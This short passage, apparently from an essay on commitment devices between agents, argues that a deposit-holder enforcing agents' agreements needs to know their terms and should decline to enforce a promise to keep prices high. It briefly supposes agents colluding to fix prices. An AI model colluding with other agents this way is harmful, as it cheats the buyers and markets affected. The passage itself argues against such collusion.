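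A deposit would make an agreement between agents harder to break, whether they are agreeing to an honest sale or to keep prices high. Whoever holds the deposit therefore needs to know what the agents are promising each other, and should refuse to enforce a promise to keep prices high.
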